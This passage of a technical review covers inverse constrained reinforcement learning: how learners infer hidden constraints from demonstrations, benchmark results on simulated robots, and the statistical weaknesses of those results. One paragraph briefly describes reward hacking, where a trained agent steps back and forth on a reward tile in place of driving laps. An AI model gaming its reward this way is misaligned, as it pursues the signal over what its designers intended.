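where $P(C)$ is the share of unconstrained trajectories that the set $C$ rules out, $|C|$ is its size, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for size. As before, $C$ must not rule out any demonstration. In the three-route example, forbidding the short route gives $\log 0.867=-0.143$. Forbidding the long route as well raises this only to −0.125, so any $\alpha$ above about 0.018 leaves the long route open.

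This rule is much less likely to forbid the long route than the KL rule is, because it is based on the long route's share before the short one is closed, which is 1.6%, rather than its share afterwards, which is 12%. Both rules are meant to avoid unnecessary constraints, but they can give different maps for the same demonstrations.

Preferring small constraints may also leave more than one possible map. Suppose the short route has five cells of its own and only one of them is dangerous. Forbidding any one of the five closes the route, so there are five equally small explanations. A learner can tell from the demonstrations that something is wrong with the short route, but not which cell is dangerous.

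The preference for the smallest constraint also doesn't show that the cells it leaves open are safe. If a pit lies in a corner that no sensible route passes, the smallest constraint still allows the agent to enter it. This makes no difference while the start and goal stay the same, but it would if someone moved the goal to the far side of the pit. Forbidding every cell the demonstrations didn't visit would keep the agent out of the pit, but could leave it no way to reach the new goal.

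### Four maps from the benchmark

Liu and colleagues included a 7 by 7 grid in their benchmark to test whether learners can recover the least restrictive constraint that explains the expert. They drew four constraint maps and generated demonstrations for each. They then compared four methods:

- BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and treats the result as the constraint.
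- GACL, adapted from imitation learning, turns the learned constraint into a penalty on the reward.
- MECL uses the maximum-entropy likelihood, with a penalty for large constraints.
- VICRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced, uses the same likelihood but infers a probability distribution for the feasibility of each action, and also penalises large constraints.

In the grid world, policy iteration replaced the methods' usual policy training. It repeatedly computes the value of every state and picks the best action in each.

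BC2L, MECL and VICRL mostly learned policies that matched the expert's well, but Liu and colleagues report that the recovered constraints differed significantly from the true ones. In most settings, the recovered set was too large. The size penalties in MECL and VICRL had only a limited effect. These judgments about the constraints come from comparing maps by eye, since Liu and colleagues give no overlap score.

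The true map is an imperfect standard for this test. Liu and colleagues asked for the least restrictive constraint but compared the answers with the maps they had drawn, which may forbid cells that the expert had no reason to enter. A learner that found the smallest sufficient constraint would leave those cells out and appear to have missed them. However, this cannot explain the benchmark results, because most of the recovered maps forbade too many cells.

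One possible explanation is that when the learner's policy takes the short five-cell route and the expert doesn't, the likelihood gradient lowers the feasibility of all five cells, although only one is forbidden. The penalty may then come too late to raise the feasibility of the other four. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 paper from which MECL derives, averages the penalty over trajectories that the expert or the current policy takes. Once the policy avoids the short route, neither visits those cells, so the penalty has little effect on their feasibility.

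### Which constraints the expert's behaviour can identify

In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) describe all the cost functions that explain an expert's behavior while making as few state-action pairs costly as possible, rather than trying to pick out one true constraint. They call this the feasible cost set.

Their test uses the reward advantage of an action, which is the extra reward from taking that action once and then following the expert's policy. The expert is assumed to earn as much as the constraint allows, which leads to the following rules:

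| Action in a given state | Reward advantage | Expected total cost, compared with the expert's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expert takes it | Any | Equal |
| The expert never takes it | Positive | Higher |
| The expert never takes it | Zero or negative | No higher |

In the three-route example, leaving the middle route for the short one has a reward advantage of 2, so it must be costly. Leaving it for the long route has an advantage of −2, so the rules do not allow an extra cost. The rules determine which actions are costly but not how costly they are. Under a hard constraint, any positive cost for the short route explains the expert's choice equally well.

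Yue and colleagues are less clear about ties. They explain informally that a route with the same reward as the expert's must break the constraint if the expert doesn't take it. Under their formal rule, however, such a route has an advantage of zero and needs no extra cost. In the Biased Pendulum, for example, crossing the limit earns nothing extra, so for an expert with perfect control the formal rule would leave out the hidden constraint.

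The results require either a hard constraint, or a soft constraint and an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. If an expert under a soft constraint mixes several actions, a learner can infer only their average cost. The soft case works with a consistent expert because such an expert passes up a higher-reward action only if they have already used the whole budget, so any action with a higher cost than the chosen one would exceed it.

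Yue and colleagues also give the learner more information than a fixed set of demonstrations does. Whenever their learner visits a state, it observes what the expert would do there. This solves the problem of the five-cell route, because the expert would turn back just before the dangerous cell but would continue to the goal from just after it. By visiting both places, the learner can find the dangerous cell between them. A recording of an expert who never entered the short route contains neither response.

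### How much exploration this takes

The learner in this setting doesn't know how the environment responds to its actions, so it must estimate both the dynamics and the expert's policy from what it sees. Yue and colleagues show that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the learner has tried it. They propose two ways to direct the learner's exploration.

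BEAR replaces the reward with the current bound on this error, so the learner explores where the bound is largest. This can waste exploration on parts of the grid that no good policy would use. PCSE, the other strategy, considers only policies that might be optimal, meaning those with a high enough estimated reward and an estimated cost close to the budget.

Ignoring constants, logarithms and the scale of the rewards and costs, the number of samples that BEAR needs is at most about

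$$n\;\sim\;\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\Delta^2\,\varepsilon^2} ,$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in the estimated long-run cost, and $\Delta$ is the size of the smallest nonzero reward advantage. Halving the allowed error multiplies the bound by four. So does halving $\Delta$, because it takes more data to tell a small sacrifice of reward from no sacrifice at all. The bound is also very sensitive to how far ahead the agent looks. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it a million times larger. This is a worst-case guarantee, though, and a given grid may need far fewer samples.

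Yue and colleagues compared BEAR and PCSE with four common exploration strategies on four grids, where a random action replaced the agent's own 5% of the time. PCSE needed the fewest samples, but all six strategies ended with similar performance. Yue and colleagues also scored the overlap between the inferred constraint and the true one, with 1 being a perfect match. On two of the four grids, the score levelled off below 1. The missing constraints had no effect on the expert's best behaviour, so further exploration would not have revealed them.

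These learners left out true constraints that didn't matter to the task, whereas the learners in the 7 by 7 benchmark mostly added constraints that weren't there. The extra information about the expert may explain much of this difference, though the maps and algorithms also differ.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare constraint inference (ICRL) with inverse reward correction, which keeps the known reward and learns a term to add to it so that the expert's behaviour becomes optimal. Their bound for ICRL is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. They attribute the difference to the reward advantage, which an ICRL learner must estimate before deciding where to put a cost.

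Both figures are upper limits, so their ratio does not prove that ICRL always needs that much more data. The experiments also suggest that ICRL needs more. On four grids, with both methods sampling uniformly, reward correction reached good performance sooner in the environment where it was trained. This result does not show whether the correction remains safe when the task changes.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

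Even a learner with unlimited demonstrations may not recover the constraint the designers had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car driving through a forest. The true constraint is that the car must not hit a tree. But a car some distance from a tree may already be going too fast to avoid it, and a safe expert never gets into that position either.

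A hypothetical car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from a wall of trees and has no room to turn, it has not failed yet, but it cannot avoid hitting the trees. The backward reachable tube is control engineers' term for the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure states themselves.

Qadri and colleagues prove that forbidding the tube leads to the same best policies as forbidding only the crash. A policy that never crashes cannot enter the tube, because from there it would crash, and a policy that stays out of the tube never crashes, because the tube includes the crash states. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot show which constraint the expert had in mind. The difference matters because changing the car changes the tube but not the positions of the trees. With brakes twice as good, for example, the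 stopping distance falls to 37.5 metres.

Qadri and colleagues also prove that an idealised form of maximum-entropy constraint inference recovers the tube exactly in a single round. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that constraints that don't affect the expert's choices remain hidden, because the two results assume different experts. The expert in Qadri and colleagues' theorem acts partly at random, so with unlimited time it would try every safe option, including pointless ones. If it never visits a state that the unconstrained learner reaches, that state must be in the tube. Neither an expert who always takes the best route nor a short recording of a partly random one provides this evidence.

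The distinction between the crash and the tube doesn't appear in ordinary grid worlds, because an agent that can turn around in any cell is never forced to enter a forbidden one. It would appear on a grid with a one-way passage leading to a pit, where forbidding the pit or forbidding the entrance to the passage would produce the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm handles this explicitly by also forbidding any action that is certain to lead to a state with no permitted way out, and repeating this until nothing changes. The benchmark's simulated robots have momentum, so a robot running towards the line at −3 may be unable to stop before crossing it.

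## How well do learners respect hidden limits on simulated robots?

A simulated robot has too many possible states for a learner to check them one at a time, as it can on a grid. The state of HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, is a list of 18 numbers, including positions, joint angles and speeds, each of which can take any value in a range. The demonstrations cover a tiny part of these possible states.

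### Reusing old trajectories

The neural network that Anwar and colleagues use for the feasibility function $\phi$ also gives values for states that no demonstration contains. The expensive part of their method is the policy. Each gradient step needs trajectories from the best policy under the current $\phi$, so in principle the method has to retrain the robot after every small change to $\phi$. They instead update $\phi$ several times using trajectories from an older policy, and correct for the trajectories being out of date by giving each recorded step the weight

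$$\omega(s_t,a_t)=\frac{\phi_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)}{\phi_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)} .$$

If the updates have lowered an action's feasibility from 0.8 to 0.4, recorded steps with that action count half as much, because a policy trained under the new $\phi$ would take that action less often.

This works only while $\phi$ stays close to its old values. An exact correction would weight a trajectory by the product of its ratios, and a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps multiplies to about 21,000. A few trajectories would then dominate the estimate. Anwar and colleagues use each step's ratio as an approximation, and train a new policy as soon as the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies passes a threshold. They tested the method on HalfCheetah with and without these two techniques, and concluded that it needs both.

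The simplest task is a small rectangular track that the agent is supposed to drive around clockwise. The agent earns a reward of 3 each time it drives onto a golden tile. An agent trained on this reward alone steps back and forth on one tile, which earns more than driving laps. This is reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. The expert drives laps, and the learner has to infer from this that stepping back and forth is not allowed.

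The other two tasks are HalfCheetah and Ant with the limit at −3. Over ten training runs with different random numbers, the method and the baseline adapted from imitation learning reached the expert's level on both robots. A plain classifier did much worse.

### Five robots

Liu and colleagues expanded this to five tasks in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. In every task, the hidden constraint limits one coordinate, the robot's horizontal position.

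| Task | State inputs | Action dimensions | Longest episode | Allowed positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 18 | 6 | 1,000 steps | $x\ge -3$ |
| Blocked Ant | 113 | 8 | 500 steps | $x\ge -3$ |
| Biased Pendulum | 4 | 1 | 100 steps | $x\ge -0.015$ |
| Blocked Walker | 18 | 6 | 500 steps | $x\ge -3$ |
| Blocked Swimmer | 10 | 2 | 500 steps | $x\le 0.5$ |

The four "Blocked" tasks mainly reward covering distance. Half-Cheetah, Walker and Swimmer also subtract some reward for large control inputs, and Ant adds a bonus for staying balanced.

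Each limit is on one side only, so a robot can respect it by going the other way. An expert that runs forwards from the start never comes near the limit at −3, and its demonstrations would look the same if the limit were at −1. A learner that infers −1 and also runs forwards gets a full score. So to do well on these tasks, a learner mostly has to find out which direction is limited. The Pendulum is an exception, because its best rewards are right beside the limit.

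### How the four methods differ

All four methods in the benchmark compare the expert's trajectories with those of the learner's policy, but they differ in how they turn that comparison into a constraint.

BC2L, the plain classifier, and MECL, the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, both use a neural network to produce $\phi$, and both train the policy with PPO-Lagrange. Suppose the network computes a raw score $f$ and converts it to a feasibility by $\phi=1/(1+e^{-f})$. If the expert visits a particular state-action pair with frequency $p_E$ and the policy visits it with frequency $p_\pi$, a training step changes $f$ in proportion to

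$$\text{BC2L: } p_E(1-\phi)-p_\pi\,\phi ,\qquad\quad \text{MECL: } (p_E-p_\pi)(1-\phi),$$

leaving out MECL's penalty for large constraints.

For a place the expert never visits, both expressions are negative, so both methods lower $\phi$ towards 0. The methods differ in places that both the expert and the policy visit. If 30% of the visits to such a place are the expert's and 70% are the policy's, BC2L settles at $\phi=0.3$. MECL keeps lowering $\phi$ as long as the policy visits more often than the expert, even though the expert's visits show the place is allowed. This should correct itself, because a lower $\phi$ makes the policy visit less.

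Once the policy matches the expert, MECL's two terms cancel and $\phi$ stops changing. BC2L's classifier can no longer distinguish the policy from the expert, so its output moves towards 0.5 everywhere they go. With the cost $1-\phi$, every safe step then has half the cost of a certain violation. Liu and colleagues also note that BC2L lies outside the maximum-entropy framework, which they say often makes the learned constraint less identifiable.

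GACL also trains a classifier, but has no budget and no adjustable penalty weight. It adds $\log\phi(s,a)$ to the reward at every step. This subtracts 0.11 where $\phi$ is 0.9, 0.69 where it is 0.5 and 4.6 where it is 0.01, and the penalty grows without limit as $\phi$ approaches 0. The effect depends on the size of the task's own reward. On the right side of the Pendulum, for example, a step earns 0.1, so a classifier output of 0.5 reduces the agent's reward to −0.59.

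VICRL estimates how certain each feasibility value is. Its network outputs two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for each state-action pair, and these define a Beta distribution over values between 0 and 1. The distribution's mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and it becomes narrower as the two numbers grow. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but a random draw falls below 0.8 about 13% of the time for the first and less than 1% of the time for the second.

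VICRL trains the network to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\phi\mid\mathcal{D})\,\|\,p(\phi)\big],$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution and $p(\phi)$ is a prior, a distribution chosen before training. The first term is the likelihood that MECL uses, averaged over draws of $\phi$. The second term penalises departures from the prior, both in how much the constraint forbids and in how widely its values spread. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy has to satisfy all the sampled constraints, which makes it cautious where the distribution is wide. Liu and colleagues' survey accordingly groups VICRL with methods for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment.

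### Violations and rewards

Liu and colleagues report these violation rates, in percent of test episodes:

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah | 0 ± 0 | 47 ± 24 | 40 ± 24 | 0 ± 0 |
| Ant | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 2 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 ± 0 | 58 ± 23 | 73 ± 17 | 39 ± 22 |
| Walker | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 19 ± 17 | 7 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 ± 23 | 84 ± 14 | 88 ± 12 | 59 ± 23 |

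The corresponding feasible rewards are:

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,478 ± 417 | 870 ± 499 | 3,025 ± 1,365 | 3,806 ± 512 |
| Ant | 7,214 ± 993 | 11,956 ± 1,981 | 8,546 ± 1,262 | 13,670 ± 2,512 |
| Pendulum | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 5.73 ± 5.60 | 1.02 ± 1.63 | 6.64 ± 4.45 |
| Walker | 28.4 ± 0.8 | 48.7 ± 4.2 | 126.8 ± 52.2 | 93.4 ± 94.0 |
| Swimmer | 578 ± 148 | 142 ± 152 | 64 ± 108 | 191 ± 155 |

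VICRL earned the most reward on Half-Cheetah, Ant and the Pendulum, MECL on Walker, and GACL on Swimmer. Liu and colleagues conclude that VICRL generally does better but that no method is consistently best. That seems fair, though the case for VICRL depends partly on the Pendulum. VICRL's average violation rate is lower than GACL's across all five tasks (21% against 28%) but higher when the Pendulum is excluded (17% against 10.5%).

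These results look worse for MECL than the earlier ones. In the tests by Anwar and colleagues, the method matched the expert on HalfCheetah with the same limit, but here it breaks the limit in 40% of episodes. The two findings may be compatible, because Anwar and colleagues averaged violations over time steps. By that measure, a robot that briefly crosses the limit in 40% of its episodes would have a violation rate close to zero. The demonstrations also came from different experts.

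### Staying safe by doing little

On Ant, the four methods hardly ever broke the limit, so reward is a more useful comparison than violation rate. GACL earned about half as much reward as VICRL, perhaps because its penalty also discouraged allowed movements.

Walker is a clearer case. GACL and BC2L never broke the limit there, but MECL, which broke it in 19% of its episodes, got more than four times as much reward as GACL. A Walker robot that falls after a few steps never breaks the limit, because the fall ends the episode before the robot can move back to −3. GACL's reward of 28.4, with a spread of only 0.8, could come from a robot that stops at about the same point every time, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

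Every step in the Pendulum earns a reward of at least 0.1. GACL collected an average of 0.85 before breaking the limit, so it lasted at most eight or nine steps on average. GACL's penalty may explain this. If the classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, a step on the right has a net reward of −0.59 and a step on the far left has a net reward of 0.31, whether or not it is past the limit.

MECL kept within the limit in 27% of its Pendulum episodes. If it had balanced the pole to the end in all of those, each would have earned at least 10, and its average would have been at least 2.7. It averaged 1.02, so the pole must have fallen early in many of the episodes counted as safe. VICRL averaged 6.64, about what a cart would earn by balancing on the right in the 61% of episodes without a violation. No method came near the 100 available to a cart that stays in the narrow band beside the limit.

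The high violation rates of BC2L, MECL and VICRL on Swimmer seem to come mainly from the inferred constraint rather than the optimiser. Liu and colleagues report that the informed agent, trained with the same algorithm, learned to stay in the allowed region. The comparison is rough because the informed agent's results appear only as training curves.

### How much five seeds can show

The robot results come from five random seeds, so each table entry covers five trained policies. MECL's 40% violation rate on Half-Cheetah could mean that each policy breaks the limit in two episodes out of five, or that two policies always break it and three never do. In the second case, an engineer could test the policies and discard the two bad ones before use, but in the first, every policy would have the problem.

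The ± figures for the violation rates do not settle this. Liu and colleagues describe them as standard deviations, but most are close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the violation rate. For MECL on Half-Cheetah, $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, which is the printed value. For BC2L on the same task, $0.47\times0.53$ is 0.25, and the printed value is 0.24. The formula $p(1-p)$ gives the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome and depends only on $p$. If the figures were calculated this way, they do not measure how much the five policies differed.

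The number of test episodes is also unclear. Liu and colleagues report 100 episodes for their main results and 50 for the appendix that lists the spreads, but the averages agree almost to the last printed digit. Two separate sets of episodes are unlikely to agree so closely, so one of these numbers is probably a mistake.

Liu and colleagues tested whether VICRL differs from the other methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results to see whether one method's tend to be larger. They applied it to the 100 runs of each of five seeds and averaged the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equal. An arrow in their results is supposed to mark a p-value of at most 0.05. BC2L's violation rate on Half-Cheetah has an arrow, but the appendix gives its p-value as 0.079.

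An average p-value of 0.079 is odd when BC2L broke the limit in 47% of episodes and VICRL in none. If BC2L had broken it in about 47 of 100 episodes with every seed, each p-value would have been far below one in a million. For the average to reach 0.079, at least one seed's p-value must have been at least that high, which means that at least one BC2L policy broke the limit in no more than four of its 100 episodes. The other four policies must then have averaged about 58%, so the outcome here seems to have depended heavily on the seed.

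The test treats test episodes as the sample, so it cannot account for this. A hundred episodes per seed can show that one trained policy is safer than another, but the evidence that one method tends to produce safer policies depends on the number of trained policies, which was five. Training more would have been feasible, since each seed took two to four hours and five more for every method and task would have taken 200 to 400 hours of computing.

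The large differences are probably real despite these doubts. VICRL and GACL had no violations on Half-Cheetah with any of the five seeds, while BC2L and MECL had many. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, VICRL and GACL differ by 328 points of reward on the same task, which is less than the spread of either method's reward.

### Treating the learner's trajectories as unlabelled

Later researchers have kept some of these tasks and changed the method. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, object that the likelihood methods push down the feasibility of every state the policy visits, including safe ones. Their alternative, PUCL, borrows from a branch of machine learning in which some examples have a positive label and the rest have no label at all. The demonstrated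 states are positive, meaning allowed. The policy's states are unlabelled, because a trajectory that cheats somewhere also passes through many allowed states. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the policy under the current constraint, run it from the same starting points as the demonstrations, and keep the trajectories that earned enough more than the expert's to suggest cheating.
2. Measure how far each state in them is from the nearest demonstrated states.
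3. Label the states beyond a chosen distance as forbidden, and add a few that may lie closer to the boundary.
4. Train a classifier on the demonstrated states and all the forbidden ones found so far, including those from earlier rounds.

Peng and Billard tested PUCL on Half-Cheetah with the limit at −3, using 30 demonstrations and ten runs. They measured how much the learned region overlapped the true one, which the benchmark does not do. Of four methods, including MECL and a plain classifier, PUCL had the highest overlap and the second-lowest rate of steps that violated the limit. They report the scores for this task only as curves.

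The distance threshold in step 3 already contains some information about the constraint. Peng and Billard set it for Half-Cheetah by running an unconstrained policy and assuming that about 80% of the states it visited were forbidden. If a robot runs backwards at a steady speed from 0 to −15, exactly 80% of its path lies beyond −3, whereas assuming 50% would suggest a limit at −7.5. PUCL measures distance in all 18 dimensions, so the assumption does not fix the limit this directly, but someone who knew nothing about the constraint would have little basis for choosing 80%. Peng and Billard acknowledge that the threshold is hard to choose and that performance depends on it.

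The tests on a simulated robot arm are more informative because the hidden constraints are not limits on a single coordinate. In one test, the arm's tip has to reach a goal without hitting tall cylinders, and PUCL learns from ten demonstrations. The resulting policy was in forbidden space in only 0.47% of its steps, so the learned constraint would look nearly perfect if judged by behaviour alone. However, the learned region had an overlap of just 0.46 with the true one. It contained 94% of the truly forbidden space, but less than half of the space it marked was actually forbidden.

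In another test, the hidden constraint is a speed limit. The arm can move at up to 0.58 m/s in each direction, but the expert keeps to 0.48 m/s along one axis and 0.19 m/s along another. PUCL's overlap was only modestly higher than MECL's (0.87 versus 0.77), but PUCL broke the limit in 3.5% of steps and MECL in 28%. This is probably because the reward favours speed, so the policy moves as fast as the learned constraint allows and spends much of its time at the boundary, where a small error in the constraint can lead to many violations.

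### Learning without a simulator

Zhang and colleagues work offline, so the constraint learner has recorded data but no simulator to practise in. In their easiest test, the learner is given the constraint's form, $x\ge\theta$, and only has to find $\theta$. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard mathematical conditions for an optimal solution under constraints. At such a solution, a constraint must block any change that would still increase the reward. So if the expert stops at some position although going further would increase the reward, the limit must be there.

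With one demonstration, the estimated limit was −2.98 for Half-Cheetah and −2.05 for Ant, where the true limit for both is −3. ICSDICE, an earlier offline method by Quan and colleagues that also used recordings from weaker policies, estimated −1.23 for Half-Cheetah and −3.99 for Ant. Both Ant estimates are off by nearly one unit, but −2.05 rules out space the robot is allowed to use, while −3.99 lets it go too far.

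When the form of the constraint is unknown, Zhang and colleagues use a neural network and add invented examples of forbidden behaviour. Their learner takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions at random, and predicts the result with a model of the robot's movement learned from the demonstrations. If the altered stretch would earn more reward than the original, including an estimate of later reward, the network learns to mark it as forbidden. The method's weak point, which Zhang and colleagues list among its limitations, is that the movement model has to predict what happens in places that no demonstration reached.

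They tested it on five robot tasks with data from the ICSDICE work, averaging over ten seeds. On Ant, their policy exceeded the limit for 15 steps of a 1,000-step episode, compared with 82 for ICSDICE's, and earned slightly more reward. On a one-legged hopping robot, the figures were 18 and 111. Across the five tasks, their method had 35% to 97% fewer violating steps than ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE's constraint learner had 200,000 extra recorded steps from weaker policies. The comparison did not include MECL or VICRL.

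Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, also work offline, but look for several constraints that explain the expert instead of one. Testing a candidate constraint normally means training a policy under it, which is slow. Their algorithm, ExICL, uses a diffusion model, a type of generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages. The model learns to produce trajectories like the recorded ones. To test a candidate, ExICL steers the noise removal towards high values of

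$$\sum_t\big[r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,c(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad c(s,a)=-\log\phi(s,a),$$

and compares the resulting trajectories with the expert's. This needs no retraining of the generator. With $\lambda=1$, the quantity in brackets is the same as GACL's modified reward.

If the trajectories match, ExICL keeps the constraint and searches for another that gives different feasibility values to the same states. For an expert that only runs forwards, ExICL might ideally return limits at −1, −2 and −3 for a person to choose from. Choosing well requires some knowledge of the true constraint, but recognising a sensible limit may be easier than writing one down. Zhao and colleagues report more accurate constraints and faster training than earlier methods on navigation, robot movement and driving tasks.

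### Can the scores be compared?

Four of these groups used a Half-Cheetah with a limit at −3, but the rest of the set-up differed:

| Work | What the constraint learner has | Training runs | How violations are counted | Is the learned limit scored? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anwar and colleagues | Demonstrations and a simulator | 10 | Average per step | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Demonstrations and a simulator | 5 | Share of episodes | No, only plotted |
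| Peng and Billard | 30 demonstrations and a simulator | 10 | Share of steps | Yes, by overlap |
| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded expert steps, no simulator | 10 | Steps per 1,000-step episode | Only when the learner is told its form |

The rewards do not match either. On Ant, Zhang and colleagues report a return of about 2,400 over 1,000-step episodes, while VICRL's return in the benchmark was 13,670 over episodes of at most 500 steps. A gap that large must come mainly from differences in how the two versions of the task calculate reward. Only comparisons within one study are safe, and even those depend on how well the new method's inventors tuned the baseline.

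## Is a learned constraint worth more than a learned penalty?

Most of the robot methods in the benchmark nest three optimisations. The innermost trains a policy, the middle one adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ that determines how heavily violations are penalised, and the outermost revises the cost function. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue that the middle one is unnecessary because ordinary IRL can learn a single corrected reward, $r-\lambda c$, and a policy trained on it will respect the hidden limit.

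If they are right, an ICRL learner on a single task is an IRL learner that is given part of the reward in advance. The result might no longer be reusable when the task or the robot changes.

### Folding the multiplier into the cost

Hugessen and colleagues start from a formula by Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, who describe constraint inference as a game. Let $J(\pi,f)$ be the average total of $f$ over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. The game is

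$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\Big].$$

The bracket is the expert's lead over the learner when both pay $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. It can also be written as

$$\big[J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\big]+\lambda\,\big[J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big],$$

which is the learner's shortfall in reward plus a charge for any cost beyond the expert's. The policy tries to make the total small, and the cost function and multiplier try to make it large. The formula has no separate budget because Kim and colleagues use the expert's own expected cost as the budget.

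In the first version, $\lambda$ and $c$ appear only as a product. A cost of 1 for crossing the lower bridge with a multiplier of 4 has the same effect as a cost of 4 with a multiplier of 1. So if the learner may choose any positive multiple of any cost function available to it, it can leave $\lambda$ at 1 and let the cost function grow instead. The game then has two levels:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[J(\pi_E,\,r-c)-J(\pi,\,r-c)\Big].$$

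This is IRL for the reward $r-c$, with $r$ already known.

The usual feasibility network does not meet the condition. Its cost, $1-\phi$, cannot exceed 1, so it cannot absorb a multiplier of 4. Hugessen and colleagues use a network whose output has no built-in upper bound. This gives up a theoretical guarantee, because Kim and colleagues' proof that the game converges requires a bounded set of cost functions. Hugessen and colleagues reply that large neural networks often fall outside the proof's conditions anyway.

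GACL, one of the four methods in the benchmark, already works in roughly this way. Its penalty has no multiplier or ceiling, so its mixed results on the robots could come from either the idea or the implementation.

### Results on the benchmark's robots

Hugessen and colleagues trained their learner on the benchmark's five robot tasks, with the benchmark's demonstrations and five random seeds. The basic version, IRL-Base, clips the learned cost to a fixed positive range and rescales the reward. A second version, IRL-Plus, makes three changes:

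- It replaces the clipping with a softer restriction to positive values, and adds a term that pulls the cost towards zero along the demonstrations, which are safe by assumption.
- It uses separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because the reward stays the same during training while the cost keeps changing.
- It periodically resets the last layer of the network that predicts future cost, so that what this network learned early on, under a poor constraint, does not hold back later training.

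IRL-Base broke the limits less often than MECL, the maximum-entropy method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the four summary statistics (such as the mean and the median). Its feasible reward was usually higher too, though not always significantly. IRL-Plus earned significantly more feasible reward than MECL on all four statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three. Most of its gain over IRL-Base came from the term that pulls the cost towards zero. Neither of the other two changes helped by itself, and together they helped only slightly.

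Hugessen and colleagues tested one argument for the three-level version, that it copes better with demonstrations that contain violations. They used Half-Cheetah with 20%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations unsafe. IRL-Plus earned more reward than MECL each time, although only the difference at 20% was significant, and both had violation rates near zero.

However, the comparison also changes the reinforcement learning algorithm. Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), while MECL uses PPO. They also tried the three-level method with SAC at six combinations of learning rates, and none worked consistently. The multiplier may make training harder, or SAC may need other adjustments to work with it. They conclude that IRL can compete with ICRL, but they decline to call it strictly better. Their results also varied a lot between seeds.

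*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up to the same work, uses Duckietown, a robotics environment for autonomous driving. The learner is rewarded for driving forward and has to infer from demonstrations that it should stay in the right-hand lane. On the larger of two simulated loops, the resulting policy spent nearly twice as much of its time in the lane as one trained on speed alone. Two other policies, one with a hand-designed reward and one from IRL with no known reward, kept to the lane better but made little progress. On a real robot, the best of the three trained policies completed a few turns around a loop.

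### Two routes and a change of reward

All these tests use the learned function for the task that produced it. Liu and colleagues object in their survey that a penalty and a constraint generalise differently, and their evidence is the two-route example, in which the expert passes up a route worth 10 for a longer one worth 9. A ban on a spot along the shorter route explains this, and so does a penalty of $1+\eta$ for any positive $\eta$. Now suppose the longer route's reward falls to $9-2\eta$:

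| | Original task | New task | New task with $\eta=0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter route, with the penalty | $9-\eta$ | $9-\eta$ | 8.5 |
| Longer route | $9$ | $9-2\eta$ | 8 |
| Choice of the penalised agent | Longer | Shorter | Shorter |
| Choice of the constrained agent | Longer | Longer | Longer |

The example depends on the penalty being only slightly larger than necessary. With a penalty of 100, the agent would stay on the longer route in the new task too. But IRL mostly stops raising the penalty once it is large enough to make the learner take the longer route, so it is unlikely to reach 100.

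Hugessen and colleagues reply that the penalty need not stay fixed. Their method learns the same function as ICRL up to a constant factor, so an engineer can reuse that function in a new task, treat it as a cost with a budget, and fit a new multiplier. In the example, the learned cost of the spot is 1.5 and the budget is zero. The multiplier rises as long as the agent crosses the spot. Once it exceeds 4/3, the shorter route is worth less than 8, so the agent takes the longer route, as it would under a ban.

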